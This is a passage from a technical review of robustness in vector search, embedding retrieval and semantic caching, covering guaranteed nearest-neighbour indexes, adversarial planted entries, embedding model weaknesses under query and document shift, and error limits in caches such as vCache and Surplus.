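| DiskANN (graph) | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 2.8 times |
| IVF-RaBitQ, 4-bit (clustering) | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 7.2 times |
| RoarGraph | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 3.2 times |

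The failures include tests in which no setting met the target during tuning, but the times exclude them. PQR-Search left at most 0.1% of test queries below the target in every test. The 4-bit clustering index also met the target every time, but it was slower and had no guarantee.

PQR-Search's advantage shrinks at lower targets. With a target of 0.9, RoarGraph was 1.7 times as fast as PQR-Search in cases where RoarGraph met the target in tuning. On stores of 100 million entries with ordinary queries, HNSW was 4.8 times as fast as PQR-Search at a target of 0.99 and 19 times as fast at 0.9. PQR-Search makes most sense for shifted queries when missing a neighbour has serious consequences, as when a service checks uploads for copies of banned images. These results come from PQR-Search's developers, and an independent test would be useful.

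Loh and Lee also tested two methods that use calibration queries to control the average error. ConANN uses these queries to set how many clusters to search for each new query. CTR accepts an HNSW result if it looks reliable, and otherwise runs a slower exact search. Both methods guarantee control of the average error only for new queries that resemble the calibration queries.

Loh and Lee broke that condition by keeping the calibration fixed and testing only queries with unusually distant neighbours. ConANN was supposed to miss at most 10% of neighbours on average, but it missed 11% to 19%, and up to 26% for the most extreme tenth of queries. CTR's average shortfall was 1.8 to 4.6 times its target on two image datasets. PQR-Search failed on at most 0.04% of these searches.

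Adding random noise to the queries instead made ConANN and CTR miss fewer neighbours, because the greater distances made them search more. This slowed CTR greatly, raising its median time on one dataset from 0.37 to 444 milliseconds. PQR-Search kept its guarantee but took 1.5 to 4.8 times as long as without noise. Random noise alone is therefore a poor test of whether a calibrated method will still work after a real change in its queries.

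After a shift, retuning on a small sample of the new queries can't confirm that an index meets a strict target. If none of 100 sampled queries falls below the target, about 3% of all the new queries could still fall below it. Even a larger sample may not be enough. In the table, several of Loh and Lee's indexes passed calibration on 1,000 queries but failed on the test queries.

### Data chosen to defeat an index

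An attacker who can arrange the stored data can make a graph search very slow. In the small graph at the start of this section, C and D pushed E off the list. If B led to 1,000 entries closer than E, the search would need a list of more than 1,000 to reach the nearest neighbour. Loh and Lee cite a result in which DiskANN, searching data built to defeat it, had to examine at least 10% of the store before finding any of the five nearest neighbours.

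Changing the index can't entirely solve this. Assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory, Loh and Lee prove that any index with a guarantee for every query needs time almost proportional to the size of the store in the worst case. On worst-case data, PQR-Search would stay accurate but lose much of its speed.

An attacker who learns the rotation can also reduce PQR-Search's accuracy by planting an entry that the third step wrongly discards. Suppose the index has 768 dimensions and the attacker wants to hide a new entry from one query. They pick a cluster other than the two closest to the query. For simplicity, let the query and the new entry both be at distance 1 from that cluster's centre.

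Suppose the query's direction, after rotation, is the pair (24, 7) repeated 384 times and scaled to length 1. The attacker builds an entry whose direction is the pair (24, −1), repeated and scaled in the same way. The cosine of the angle between them is

ρ = (24·24 − 7·1)/(25·√577) ≈ 0.948

so the new entry is only about 0.32 away from the query. But the index stores only the signs, plus and minus, which would be the same if the −1 were −24. It estimates ρ by adding up the query's coordinates with those signs and dividing by the same sum for the entry:

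ρ̂ = (17/25)/(25/√577) ≈ 0.653

If the operator wants all 10 nearest neighbours with a failure probability of 1%, the allowance for error, κε, is about 0.10, which raises the estimate to about 0.76. With a radius of 0.45, the index keeps the entry only if this estimate is at least 0.90, so it discards the entry even though it may be the query's nearest neighbour.

The attack works because changing 7 to −1 hardly moves the entry but flips half its stored bits. A real query's coordinates wouldn't be so regular, but many of them would be small enough to exploit in the same way.

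A fresh rotation restores the guarantee, as long as the attacker doesn't know the new rotation. The planted entry doesn't move, but its coordinates in the new rotation are no longer the ones the attacker chose. The chance that the index discards it is then at most one in 1,000. In an experiment with 32 dimensions and δ set to 5%, Loh and Lee inserted entries chosen with knowledge of the rotation, and the search failed on 67 of 68 queries. When they tested the same entries with 24 new rotations, the average failure rate was 0.49%.

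An attacker who can't see the rotation may still learn which queries fail by watching the search results. Someone trying to get a banned image past a copy detector knows the original is in the store, so they can keep altering their copy until the search misses the original, then reuse that version. The guarantee doesn't cover queries chosen this way. Hashing indexes that use randomly chosen hash functions should have the same weakness, because their guarantees also assume that the queries don't depend on the random choice. Finding a failure by trial and error may take a long time, though. On the two datasets where PQR-Search failed most often, only about one search in 2,500 lost any neighbour.

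Even without an attacker, a system's data can depend on past results, for example if it stores each upload for which it finds no match. Loh and Lee show that the failure probability is then at most (1 + j)δ, where j is the number of earlier searches since the last change of rotation whose results determined what was stored. This holds if those searches are meant to find every true neighbour and what is stored depends only on the distances found. With δ set to 0.01%, the limit reaches 1% after 99 such searches. On six datasets, queries took 1.37 times as long with this setting as with a δ of 1%.

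## How does a change of subject or wording lower retrieval quality?

A search that always finds the closest document in embedding space can still return the wrong one, because the closest document may not answer the question. How often this happens depends on what the embedding model learned from its training examples.

Developers usually train these models on matched pairs, such as a web search question and a passage that answers it. At each step, the model embeds a batch of questions and passages, and training moves each question towards its own passage and away from the rest. For a question q with matching passage d⁺, training minimises

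−log( exp(s(q, d⁺)/t) / Σ exp(s(q, d)/t) )

where s is the similarity, t is a small constant, and the sum runs over every passage d in the batch. Suppose t is 0.1, the matching passage has a similarity of 0.8, and two passages on other subjects have 0.3 and 0.2. The loss is then only 0.009, so training has almost nothing left to correct.

Suppose the question is about a medicine, and the batch also includes a passage that gives ten times the right dose and has a similarity of 0.79 to the question. The loss jumps to 0.65, and training pushes the question away from the wrong passage. Without such passages, a model can reach a low loss by recognising only the subject and may never learn that the dose matters.

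Many embedding models seem to overlook numerical details. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025), 13 models averaged 54% accuracy on a test of such details, where guessing would give 50%. For 19 of the 24 models in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026), the similarity between two numbers followed their spelling more closely than their value. Such models would tend to place 1999 closer to 1990 than to 2000.

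Negation also lowers retrieval quality. *NevIR* (2023) tested models on pairs of passages that differ in a negation, with one question for each passage. A model got credit only if it ranked the passages correctly for both questions. Guessing would score 25%, but no model that turns each question and passage into a single embedding scored above 12%. A model that ignores the negation tends to prefer the same passage for both questions, which earns no credit. After extra training on such pairs, single-embedding models reached about 50% in *Reproducing NevIR* (2025), while cross-encoders, which read the question and passage together, reached about 75%.

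Retrieval is harder for new terms and unfamiliar languages because the model's training data may contain no useful pairs for them. Wei, Han and Yang report in *Adapting General-Purpose Embedding Models to Private Datasets Using Keyword-based Retrieval* that general models do worse on companies' private documents, which often contain specialised terms.

### Questions, documents and right answers

Suppose a hospital library holds a US guideline on heart attacks, a European one, and a list of clinics in Michigan. The hospital follows the US guideline, and a search for "heart attack treatment" ranks it first. Three different changes can each put the wrong document on top:

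| Change | Ranking before | Ranking after | Right document after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff start typing "MI treatment", using the abbreviation for myocardial infarction | US guideline, European guideline, Michigan clinics | Michigan clinics, US guideline, European guideline | US guideline |
| The library adds a guide to paying for heart attack treatment | US guideline, European guideline, Michigan clinics | Payment guide, US guideline, European guideline, Michigan clinics | US guideline |
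| The hospital adopts the European guideline | US guideline, European guideline, Michigan clinics | US guideline, European guideline, Michigan clinics | European guideline |

A better embedding model might fix the first two rankings, but it can't fix the third, because neither the question nor the documents have changed. The operator has to supply new information, such as fresh relevance labels or a rule that prefers European guidelines.

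The usual measure of ranking quality is nDCG@10, which gives more credit for relevant documents near the top of the first ten results. A relevant document in position r adds 1/log₂(r + 1) to the total. We divide this total by the best possible total and multiply by 100, so scores range from 0 to 100. If there is only one relevant document, the score is 100 when it ranks first, 63 when it ranks second and 0 when it ranks below tenth. Each change in the table therefore lowers the score from 100 to 63.

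### Early tests outside the training domain

*BEIR* (2021) introduced a benchmark of 18 datasets to test how well retrievers perform on subjects and tasks they weren't trained for. Most of the neural systems it compared were trained on MS MARCO, a large collection of web search questions. On MS MARCO, an embedding model called TAS-B scored 40.8, while BM25, the standard keyword formula, scored 22.8. Across the other datasets, TAS-B averaged 2.8% below BM25, and ANCE, another model trained on MS MARCO, averaged 7.4% below it. On Touché-2020, which tests retrieval of arguments on debatable questions, TAS-B scored 16.2 and BM25 scored 36.7.

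The comparison was somewhat unfair to embeddings because annotators often judge only the documents that existing systems find, and the benchmark counts everything else as irrelevant. On TREC-COVID, a test of searches for coronavirus research, annotators had not judged 31.8% of TAS-B's top ten results, compared with 6.4% of BM25's. After the researchers added the missing judgments, ANCE rose from 65.4 to 73.5 while BM25 rose only from 65.6 to 66.8, which put ANCE clearly ahead. TAS-B rose too, but only to 55.5. It tended strongly to retrieve short texts, and half its results on this dataset were no more than about ten words long.

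### Current models

Newer embedding models built from large language models now beat BM25 comfortably on most of those datasets. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) compared nine retrievers on 30 datasets using exact search, so none of the errors come from an approximate index. The table shows average nDCG@10 for seven of the retrievers. The last column is for a BEIR dataset in which the task is to find duplicates of Quora questions.

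| Retriever | BEIR (13 datasets) | BRIGHT | BrowseComp-Plus | Quora duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 42.0 | 14.5 | 4.1 | 76.9 |
| Contriever | 47.3 | 15.0 | 6.7 | 86.4 |
| BGE-M3 | 50.3 | 12.2 | 5.7 | 88.6 |
| Qwen3 | 64.9 | 22.7 | 19.4 | 89.0 |
| GTE | 62.8 | 23.3 | 17.6 | 89.6 |
| DIVER | 53.5 | 29.0 | 17.5 | 88.4 |
| ReasonEmbed | 48.3 | 37.9 | 16.5 | 48.5 |

In BRIGHT, a question and its relevant documents may share few words, as with a maths problem and the theorem that solves it. In BrowseComp-Plus, retrievers must find evidence in long, noisy web pages. Retrievers score far lower on both than on BEIR. *Reasoning Quality Matters* (2026) reports the same gap for a smaller Qwen3 model, which averages 64.1 on ordinary English retrieval and 16.3 on BRIGHT, barely above BM25's score on BRIGHT.

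DIVER and ReasonEmbed were trained specifically for reasoning-heavy questions, and this seems to have made them less accurate elsewhere. ReasonEmbed, which builds on the same family of language models as Qwen3, scored 15.2 points higher than Qwen3 on BRIGHT but 16.6 points lower on BEIR. On Quora duplicates it scored far below even BM25, which would make it a poor choice for a semantic cache. DIVER kept its accuracy on Quora, so training for reasoning doesn't always do this much damage.

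Li and colleagues also adjusted the scores for the difficulty of each dataset, and some of the adjusted figures exaggerate ReasonEmbed's weakness. They estimate its score on documents from online communities at 4.5, although it scored at least 35.5 on every dataset in that group. Quora supplies about 88% of the group's questions and is easy for most models. The adjustment probably lowered ReasonEmbed's score to offset that easiness, although ReasonEmbed had not benefited from it.

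### Have the models seen the tests?

High scores on public datasets may partly reflect training on them. *HAKARI-Bench* (2026) notes that BGE-M3's disclosed training data include MS MARCO and the multilingual collection MIRACL, both of which are also sources for retrieval benchmarks. A model can also be trained on test questions by accident, when they appear in the web pages used in its early training. In *Benchmarking LLMs on the Massive Sound Embedding Benchmark (MSEB)* (2026), the researchers suspect that a Gemini embedding model had seen data close to their test set, because it found over 10 percentage points more of the relevant items than its peers. But a better model would also score higher, so the gap is only weak evidence that it had seen such data.

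Private tests are a more direct check. Hugging Face's *Introducing RTEB* (2025) announced a benchmark with 20 public datasets and 13 private ones, and reported a "notable drop" on the private ones for some models, without giving figures. The drop could reflect weakness in languages other than English rather than memorisation of the public tests, because seven of the private datasets are in German, French or Japanese, while most of the public ones are in English or consist of code. Memorisation could also raise the private scores and so go undetected, because some private datasets reuse public ones. The benchmark's leaderboard page, MTEB's *RTEB Multilingual*, now says that the maintainers have temporarily removed the private column.

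Another approach is to use documents written after the models finished training. *SHELF* (2026) does this with computer-generated library records, and notes that the timing rules out direct overlap with the training data but doesn't remove biases from how the records were generated.

### Typing errors and rewording

Li and colleagues tested how much wording matters by automatically changing the questions and leaving the documents unchanged. On MS MARCO, a typing error in one word lowered Contriever's nDCG@10 by about 42% and BGE-M3's by about 17%. Qwen3, GTE and a similar general-purpose model lost 6% to 12%, while DIVER and ReasonEmbed lost about 27%. The newer general-purpose models are therefore more robust to typing errors, but building a retriever on a language model doesn't guarantee that robustness.

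Replacing a word with a synonym lowered every model's scores on MS MARCO by 22% to 27%. This probably overstates the effect of real synonyms, because part of the loss comes from questions that the program damaged. In one example, it changed "come out" to "arriving out" in a question about when a phone was released.

Rewording the whole question lowered retrieval quality by 13% to 20% on MS MARCO but only about 3% on HotpotQA. Li and colleagues suggest that question length explains part of the difference. MS MARCO's questions average six words and HotpotQA's almost 18, and a longer question usually keeps enough clues to find the right text after its wording changes.

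The effect also depends on the style of the new wording. *Hybrid Retrieval for COVID-19 Literature* (2026) compared embedding search with SPLADE, a learned version of keyword search. Conversational questions lowered the embedding search's score by 11.6% and SPLADE's by 2.3%. Semi-technical wording affected SPLADE more, lowering its score by 14.2%, compared with 9.9% for embedding search. Merging the two ranked lists gave the best score for every style, but that score still fell by up to 13.6%.

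Lower retrieval quality can make the final answer less accurate. *How You Ask Matters!* (2026) tested systems in which a language model decides when to search. In one setup with Contriever, accuracy on a set of multi-step questions fell from 37.6% to 23.0% with spelling errors and to 17.9% when people reworded the questions. The language model also reads the altered question, so worse retrieval may explain only part of the drop.

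### When the documents change

Developers constantly rewrite software documentation, which makes it a natural test. In *Still Fresh?*, Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues (2026) used 203 programming questions about LangChain, a toolkit for building applications with language models, to search snapshots of ten related code repositories from October 2024 and October 2025. In that year, LangChain's own repository shrank from about 11,000 pieces of text to 3,600.

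Scores are in α-nDCG@10, a version of nDCG that gives less credit for repeating a fact an earlier result already covered. Of the 14 retrievers, 12 scored lower on the newer snapshot, but most of the losses were small. The larger Qwen3 model fell from 50.3 to 48.0, and BM25 fell from 22.8 to 18.7. The models' ranking hardly changed, so an operator would have made much the same choice of retriever in either year.

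The losses were small partly because of how the study defined relevance. A language model counted a document as relevant if it supported at least one key fact from the original answer, and the researchers made new judgements for each snapshot. Many of the relevant documents in 2025 came from other projects. For one question about an import error, LangChain supplied 91.7% of the relevant texts in 2024, but a year later the largest source was LlamaIndex, a competing toolkit. Someone who uses LangChain may get little help from instructions for LlamaIndex. The original answers also stayed fixed, so the test can't show whether they were still correct.

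*LongEval at CLEF 2025* (Cancellieri, El-Ebshihy and colleagues, 2025) tested retrieval systems on monthly snapshots from the French search engine Qwant. The questions, the pages and the relevance judgements, which were estimated from users' clicks, all changed between snapshots. Teams trained their systems on data up to February 2023 and ran them unchanged on the months from March to August. The best systems stayed in roughly the same order, but a drop in any system's score wouldn't show which of the three changes caused it.

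### What brings the accuracy back?

Training on the new subject can help a lot. When an operator has documents but no questions, a language model can write the questions. *BEIR* tested this by generating five questions per document and training TAS-B further on the resulting pairs. TAS-B's score rose from 48.1 to 61.9 on TREC-COVID and from 31.4 to 34.7 on questions from technical forums, but it fell from 46.3 to 35.8 on NQ, a set of questions about Wikipedia.

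The researchers trained a separate model for each dataset, so the model that got worse at searching NQ had adapted only to NQ's own collection. One possible reason for the loss is that they generated questions for at most 100,000 documents, less than 4% of that collection. Wei and colleagues use BM25's rankings of a company's documents as the training signal, so their generated questions don't need reliable answers.

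Combining several searches requires no training. *FreshStack* (2025), the benchmark that Kuissi and colleagues extended, covers five software topics with questions from 2023 and 2024. Its fusion method adds the scores from BM25 and three embedding models. A reranker can then rescore the top 100 results. The table gives α-nDCG@10.

| Topic | BM25 | Best single embedding model | Fusion | Fusion and reranker |
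|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | 23.0 | 30.4 | 33.7 | 39.7 |
| Yolo (computer vision) | 13.7 | 27.0 | 30.4 | 41.6 |
| Laravel (websites) | 31.9 | 34.8 | 42.6 | 31.9 |
| Angular (websites) | 25.9 | 32.3 | 38.5 | 31.8 |
| Godot (games) | 14.4 | 28.2 | 26.5 | 34.0 |

Fusion beat the best single model on four of the five topics, even though BM25 was the weakest or nearly the weakest of the combined models. The reranker then helped on three topics but undid all the gains from fusion on Laravel and Angular. On those two topics, it did better with BM25's results alone (41.4 and 34.6) than with the stronger fused list. The embedding models may have added plausible but wrong documents that the reranker ranked above the right ones. An operator should test a reranker on their own subject before adding it, especially because it adds delay. In *BEIR*'s tests, reranking 100 results took 450 milliseconds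 on a graphics processor, while an embedding search took 14 to 20.

A language model can also rewrite the question before the search. According to *Lighting the Way for BRIGHT* (2025), systems that expand questions this way score more than 10 points higher on BRIGHT than those that use the original wording. On newer subjects, the result depends on what the language model writes. When *FreshStack* had GPT-4o split each question into simpler ones, fusion improved by 2.5 to 5.2 points on Laravel, Angular and Godot, barely changed on Yolo and lost 1.5 points on LangChain. When GPT-4o instead guessed an answer and the system searched for documents similar to the guess, the score fell by 6.2 points on LangChain and 9.5 on Angular, probably because GPT-4o didn't know the latest versions of the software and its guesses led the search towards the wrong documents.

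## Can a cache limit its wrong answers, and does the limit hold as traffic changes?

A semantic cache returns a single stored answer, so ranking a slightly wrong entry first produces a false hit, even without an attacker. For example, an analyst might ask for monthly active users in the first quarter of 2025 and get the figure for the first quarter of 2024. A retriever that makes the same mistake often still has the right document further down its list.

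Rathore, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources*, describe a system at PayPal that answers business questions of this kind. They report that cosine similarity is often above 0.95 between questions that differ only in the period, and between questions about revenue growth and questions about revenue decline. Their cache therefore uses similarity only as a first filter. It then compares the new question with the stored one on specific details (such as metric, region or period), type of analysis and direction of change (rise or fall). Finally, it rejects stored answers that are too old. If any check fails, the question goes to the full system.

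They tested the cache on 54 rewordings that should have hit and 146 questions that should have missed. The embedding filter passed all 146 of those questions but blocked 7 of the rewordings. Later checks rejected all 146. Without those checks, the cache would have returned 193 answers at the same threshold, 146 of them (76%) wrong. A higher threshold might have rejected some of the wrong matches but could also have blocked more rewordings.

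That 76% doesn't describe ordinary traffic, because Rathore and colleagues chose questions that embeddings confuse. They also didn't run GPTCache for comparison. The 146 questions came from only 38 originals, so the perfect score is weaker evidence than 146 independent successes. Still, the extra checks take only about 20 milliseconds, and a hit takes 0.4 seconds compared with 3.4 for a miss. The checks suit business data because an operator can list the metrics, regions and periods in advance, which isn't possible for a general chatbot.

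### Why one threshold doesn't fit every entry

Most semantic caches have no such checks and use the same threshold for every entry. *GPT Semantic Cache* (2024) chose its threshold in a common way, by testing values from 0.6 to 0.9 on a validation set, and settled on 0.8. At that threshold, up to 68.8% of questions hit the cache, and over 97% of the hits were right.

A threshold chosen this way can still be wrong for most individual entries. In *vCache*, Schroeder, Desai and colleagues (2025) examined matches among 45,000 classification prompts. The similarities of right and wrong matches overlapped heavily, with averages of 0.84 and 0.85. The best threshold for an entry ranged from 0.71 to 1.0. With a shared threshold of 0.85, an entry that needs only 0.71 loses valid hits, while one that needs 0.97 returns wrong answers. An entry about a quarterly figure probably needs a high threshold,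 because many nearly identical questions have different answers.

A fixed threshold also becomes riskier as the cache fills, because each new entry gives later questions another chance of a wrong match. By the end of a test on 150,000 web searches, even a cache with a threshold of 0.99 had given wrong answers to 1.7% of all questions.

### How vCache decides

vCache lets the operator choose a limit δ on the chance that a question gets a wrong answer from the cache. It learns a separate rule for each entry, as follows:

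1. A question arrives, and the cache finds the nearest stored entry and its similarity s.
2. The cache looks up that entry's record, which lists the similarities of earlier questions and whether the stored answer was right for each.
3. It fits a curve to the record, which estimates the chance that the stored answer is right at similarity s.
4. It lowers this estimate to allow for uncertainty, then calculates how often it can safely reuse the answer.
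5. It draws a random number to decide whether to reuse the answer or call the model.
6. If it calls the model, it compares the new answer with the stored one and adds the result to the entry's record. If the answers differ, it stores the new question and answer as a separate entry.

The curve in step 3 is a sigmoid, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1:

p(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(s − t)))

Here t is the similarity at which the stored answer has an even chance of being right, and γ sets how steeply the curve rises. A call to the model counts as correct by definition, so only reuse can cause an error. The chance of an error is the chance of reuse multiplied by 1 − p, and it stays within δ if

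chance of reuse ≤ δ / (1 − p)

With a 1% limit on wrong answers, a cache can always reuse an answer that is 99% likely to be right. An answer that is 95% likely to be right can be reused 20% of the time, and one that is 50% likely to be right only 2% of the time.

The margin in step 4 can greatly reduce reuse. For an entry with t = 0.80 and γ = 40, the curve gives p = 0.982 for a new question with a similarity of 0.90, which allows reuse 56% of the time. But if the entry's record is too short to locate t precisely, the 95% upper confidence bound on t might be 0.85. vCache then recalculates the curve with t = 0.85 and multiplies the result by 0.95, which lowers the estimate of p to 0.84 and the permitted reuse to 6%. vCache tries different confidence levels and uses the one that permits the most reuse.

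Schroeder and colleagues compared this rule with simpler ones on 60,000 chatbot prompts. The last column divides the error rate by the hit rate.

| Rule | Wrong cached answers, share of all questions | Hit rate | Share of hits that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 0.99 | 2.5% | 37% | 6.8% |
| One learned threshold, limit 3% | 2.5% | 26% | 9.6% |
| Curve for each entry, no margin | 2.1% | 68% | 3.1% |
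| vCache, limit 2% | 0.5% | 41% | 1.2% |
| vCache, limit 5% | 2.0% | 54% | 3.7% |

Most of the improvement over a fixed threshold comes from giving each entry its own curve. At an error rate of about 2%, the margin lowers the hit rate from 68% to 54%, but without it the operator can't control the error rate or set a limit in advance.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem in the vCache paper says that, for any question x and any number of earlier questions,

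Pr(vCache's answer to x = the model's answer to x) ≥ 1 − δ

The limit assumes that questions are independent draws from one unchanging distribution and that a sigmoid correctly describes every entry. An attacker who plants entries violates the first assumption, because planted questions aren't random draws.

The evidence for the second assumption is limited. Schroeder and colleagues plotted the two entries with the most results in one test (42 and 33), and both showed roughly the expected shape. The average over all entries did too, but an average can have that shape even if many individual entries don't. Most entries have too few results to check.

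The tested program also differs slightly from the proof, which allows for uncertainty in both t and γ. The program allows for uncertainty in t but treats its estimate of γ as exact, so the margin may be too small when a short record makes the curve look steeper than it is.

Even if both assumptions hold, the theorem doesn't protect every user equally. Suppose 99.2% of questions at a certain similarity to the 2024 entry are rewordings and the other 0.8% ask about 2025. With an error limit of 1% and a long enough record, vCache can reuse the 2024 figure every time. It then stays within its limit while giving the wrong answer to everyone who asks about 2025 at that similarity.

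### Does the limit survive a change in traffic?

In *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, Cui, Ma and Tang (2026) tested vCache with error limits of 0.5%, 1% and 2% on five streams of questions. The hardest stream had 45,000 classification prompts sorted by class, so the traffic changed each time a new class began.

vCache stayed within its limit in 14 of the 15 combinations. The exception was the sorted stream with a limit of 2%, where the error rate averaged 2.3% and reached 2.9% in the worst run. A threshold frozen after the first tenth of the stream did far worse. With a limit of 1%, it ended with wrong answers to 11% to 13% of all questions, because the early questions didn't resemble the later ones.

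vCache's continued learning therefore helps, but it has a weakness. The cache learns whether a match was right only when it calls the model. Once it is confident enough to reuse an answer every time at some similarity, it gets no new evidence there, and it can't notice if the traffic changes.

Cui and colleagues describe a second stream as drifting, but Schroeder and colleagues, who built it, say they shuffled it at random. So only the sorted stream clearly tests change over time, and an abrupt change of class may not resemble a gradual change in what users ask.

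Cui and colleagues' cache, Surplus, continually audits a random fifth of its would-be hits by calling the model and comparing its answer with the cached one. If it audits 2,000 of 10,000 would-be hits and finds that 15 would have been wrong, it estimates that about 60 of the other 8,000 were wrong too. When estimated errors exceed the limit, Surplus accepts fewer matches.

This estimate is correct on average for any order of questions, because the cache chooses the audits at random. Any single estimate can still be too low, so this doesn't prove that the error rate will stay within the limit. However, Surplus stayed within the limit in all 15 combinations, and its worst run used 84% of the allowance.

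### How much of the allowance goes unused?

On the three shuffled streams, vCache made only 12% to 55% of the errors its limit allowed. This table shows the results for a limit of 1%. The false-hit rates are again errors divided by hits.

| Stream | vCache: errors | vCache: hits | vCache: false hits | Surplus: errors | Surplus: hits | Surplus: false hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot prompts | 0.12% | 16.4% | 0.7% | 0.52% | 25.5% | 2.0% |
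| Classification | 0.50% | 17.4% | 2.9% | 0.63% | 25.5% | 2.5% |
| Web searches | 0.41% | 3.5% | 12% | 0.66% | 6.9% | 9.6% |
| Classification, sorted | 0.37% | 38.9% | 1.0% | 0.65% | 36.4% | 1.8% |
| Mixed | 0.41% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 0.64% | 9.5% | 6.7% |

vCache loses many hits because each entry has to build up its own record. It never reuses an answer whose record has fewer than four results, and between a third and two thirds of its decisions on the shuffled streams met such an entry. The first asking creates the entry and the next four fill its record, so a question has to come up six times before the cache can save a call. Many web searches never repeat that often, and about 30% of those in the test had no rewording at all.

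Surplus avoids this by letting rewordings of the same question share their records. It also applies the limit to the whole stream, so very safe matches leave room for slightly riskier ones. It had 40% more hits than vCache across the shuffled streams, but vCache did better on the sorted stream at a limit of 1%.

*MVR-cache* (2026) keeps vCache's decision rule but compares questions segment by segment, using a model trained for each dataset. It reports more hits within the same error limit. In Cui and colleagues' test on web searches, hits rose only slightly, from 3.0% to 3.2% of questions at a limit of 1%.

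The false-hit columns show a more serious problem than lost savings. The limit applies to errors across all questions, including the many that went to the model. On web searches, vCache stayed well within its 1% limit, but about one in eight of the answers it took from the cache was wrong. With a limit δ and a hit rate h, the false-hit rate (the share of cached answers that are wrong) can be as high as δ/h, which is 29% here. vCache's random choices add to the false hits because they occasionally reuse answers with a fairly high estimated chance of being wrong. An operator who cares about the people who receive cached answers should also set a limit on false hits.

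### Wrong, or only different from the model?

vCache counts a stored answer as right if it matches what the model would have said. If the model makes the same mistake every time, the cache can repeat that mistake indefinitely without using any of its allowance.

In *Many Steps into One*, Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026) tested language models on questions that require several steps of reasoning over facts that change. Qwen3-8B answered 37.9% of the questions correctly without any stored answers, so a cache that copied its answers perfectly would have been wrong about 62% of the time.

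Such a cache would still satisfy the theorem, which promises only agreement with the model. The chance of a wrong answer is at most

Pr(the model is wrong) + Pr(the cache differs from the model)

and vCache limits only the second term. If a model is wrong 5% of the time and the cache's limit is 1%, up to 6% of users may get a wrong answer. For hard questions the first term can be so large that the second hardly matters.

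Even agreement with the model is hard to measure when answers are long. For these, vCache uses a language model to judge whether two answers are equivalent, so its error limit depends on how strict the judge is. When Cui and colleagues replaced a small judge with a larger one from the same family, the larger judge accepted fewer matches, and both caches served 44% to 62% as many hits as before.

The benchmark's labels may also count too many questions as equivalent. For web searches, Schroeder and colleagues had a small model compare pairs of questions, then merged the matching pairs into groups. If A matches B and B matches C, then A and C count as equivalent, even if the model would have rejected that pair. Cui and colleagues found these labels looser than human reviewers' judgements, so the true error rates on web searches are probably higher than those in the table.

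### When a right answer goes out of date

Expiry times limit how long a cache repeats an outdated answer. Shorter expiry times reduce the number of hits, but if they are too long, outdated answers alone can reach the permitted error rate. Suppose a price changes at random, every ten days on average, and the cache keeps answers for one day. If questions arrive evenly over that day, about 5% of hits return an old price. Keeping that below 1% would require an expiry time of about five hours.

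If the operator knows when the facts change, the cache can delete the affected answers immediately. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, this prevented stale answers when the cache received notice of every change. If nobody announces a change, the system has to detect that a stored answer has started to fail.

Many systems that store lessons or answers for AI agents try to limit wrong answers by counting successes and failures. ExpeL, for example, starts each lesson with a score of 2, adds 1 for a vote in favour, subtracts 1 for a vote against and deletes the lesson when the score reaches 0. If each use produces one vote and a change in the facts raises the failure rate from 5% to 25%, the score still rises by 0.5 per use on average. The system may therefore never delete the lesson, and Zhou and colleagues put the chance that it never does at 89% or more.

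A better counter gives failures more weight than successes. For the same change, the best weights make one failure count about as much as seven successes. With a threshold that removes a healthy answer only once in about 160,000 uses, such a counter detects the change within 41 uses on average, while one that weighs successes and failures equally takes more than 200. On questions about facts that change, counters modelled on ExpeL and a similar system served 7 to 13.5 times as many stale answers as Zhou and colleagues' method.

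vCache's records probably have a similar weakness, because the curve gives old results as much weight as new ones. After a change, an entry with forty past successes could need many failures before its curve moved far enough.

No method that judges each stored answer only by its own record can reliably learn to trust a rarely used answer before its facts change. Suppose the system must tell answers that are right 95% of the time from those right 75% of the time, with a 5% risk of trusting a bad one. Zhou and colleagues' formula requires about 21 checked uses. If the facts change every ten days on average, the cache could answer about 98% of requests for a question that arrives 100 times a day, but only about 12% for one that arrives once a day. Pooling records, as Surplus does, may help with rare questions.

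### Checking a match after replying

Checking every match with a language model can catch errors, but it makes the user wait. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (Singh, Wang and colleagues, 2026) moves the check to after the reply. Its system, Krites, has a fixed cache of answers prepared and reviewed in advance, and an ordinary cache that fills up as users ask questions.

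Suppose the fixed cache contains a reviewed answer to "Can my dog have honey?" and a user asks "What's the word on my dog having honey?" The similarity falls just below the threshold, so the user gets an answer from the ordinary cache or the model. In the background, a second model checks whether the reviewed answer would have fit the user's question. If so, Krites stores that answer in the ordinary cache under the new wording, and the next person who asks that way gets the reviewed answer.

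In simulations, this raised the share of questions that received a reviewed answer by up to 136% for chatbot prompts and 290% for web searches. The total number of hits stayed the same, so the method improves answers without reducing model calls. These figures assume a judge that always agrees with the benchmark's labels. In a separate check, Claude Opus 4.5 agreed with people on 99 of 100 borderline pairs, though the true disagreement rate could still be about 5%.

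The judge in Krites doesn't check cache hits, so if the 2025 question matches the 2024 entry above the threshold, the user gets the wrong figure. In Cui and colleagues' tests, a version of Krites with a perfect judge stayed within the error limit in only 6 of 15 combinations, presumably because the errors came from matches the judge hadn't checked. The judge also approves an answer for one wording only, but the ordinary cache then returns it for any question similar enough to that wording.

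Delayed checks can also hide an answer's age. Krites's copies follow the ordinary cache's expiry rules, so if the expiry time runs from when Krites makes the copy, an answer written months ago counts as new. Singh and colleagues have the judge consider freshness before approving a copy, but the judge can't reject an outdated answer without information that the facts have changed. Storing the original answer's date with each copy would let the cache expire the copy on time.

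## What goes wrong when a model stores its own confident predictions?

A semantic cache can repeat a language model's unchecked mistakes. Some image classifiers also store a model's unchecked answers, but use them as evidence when labelling later images. One wrong label can therefore cause the classifier to mislabel many similar images.

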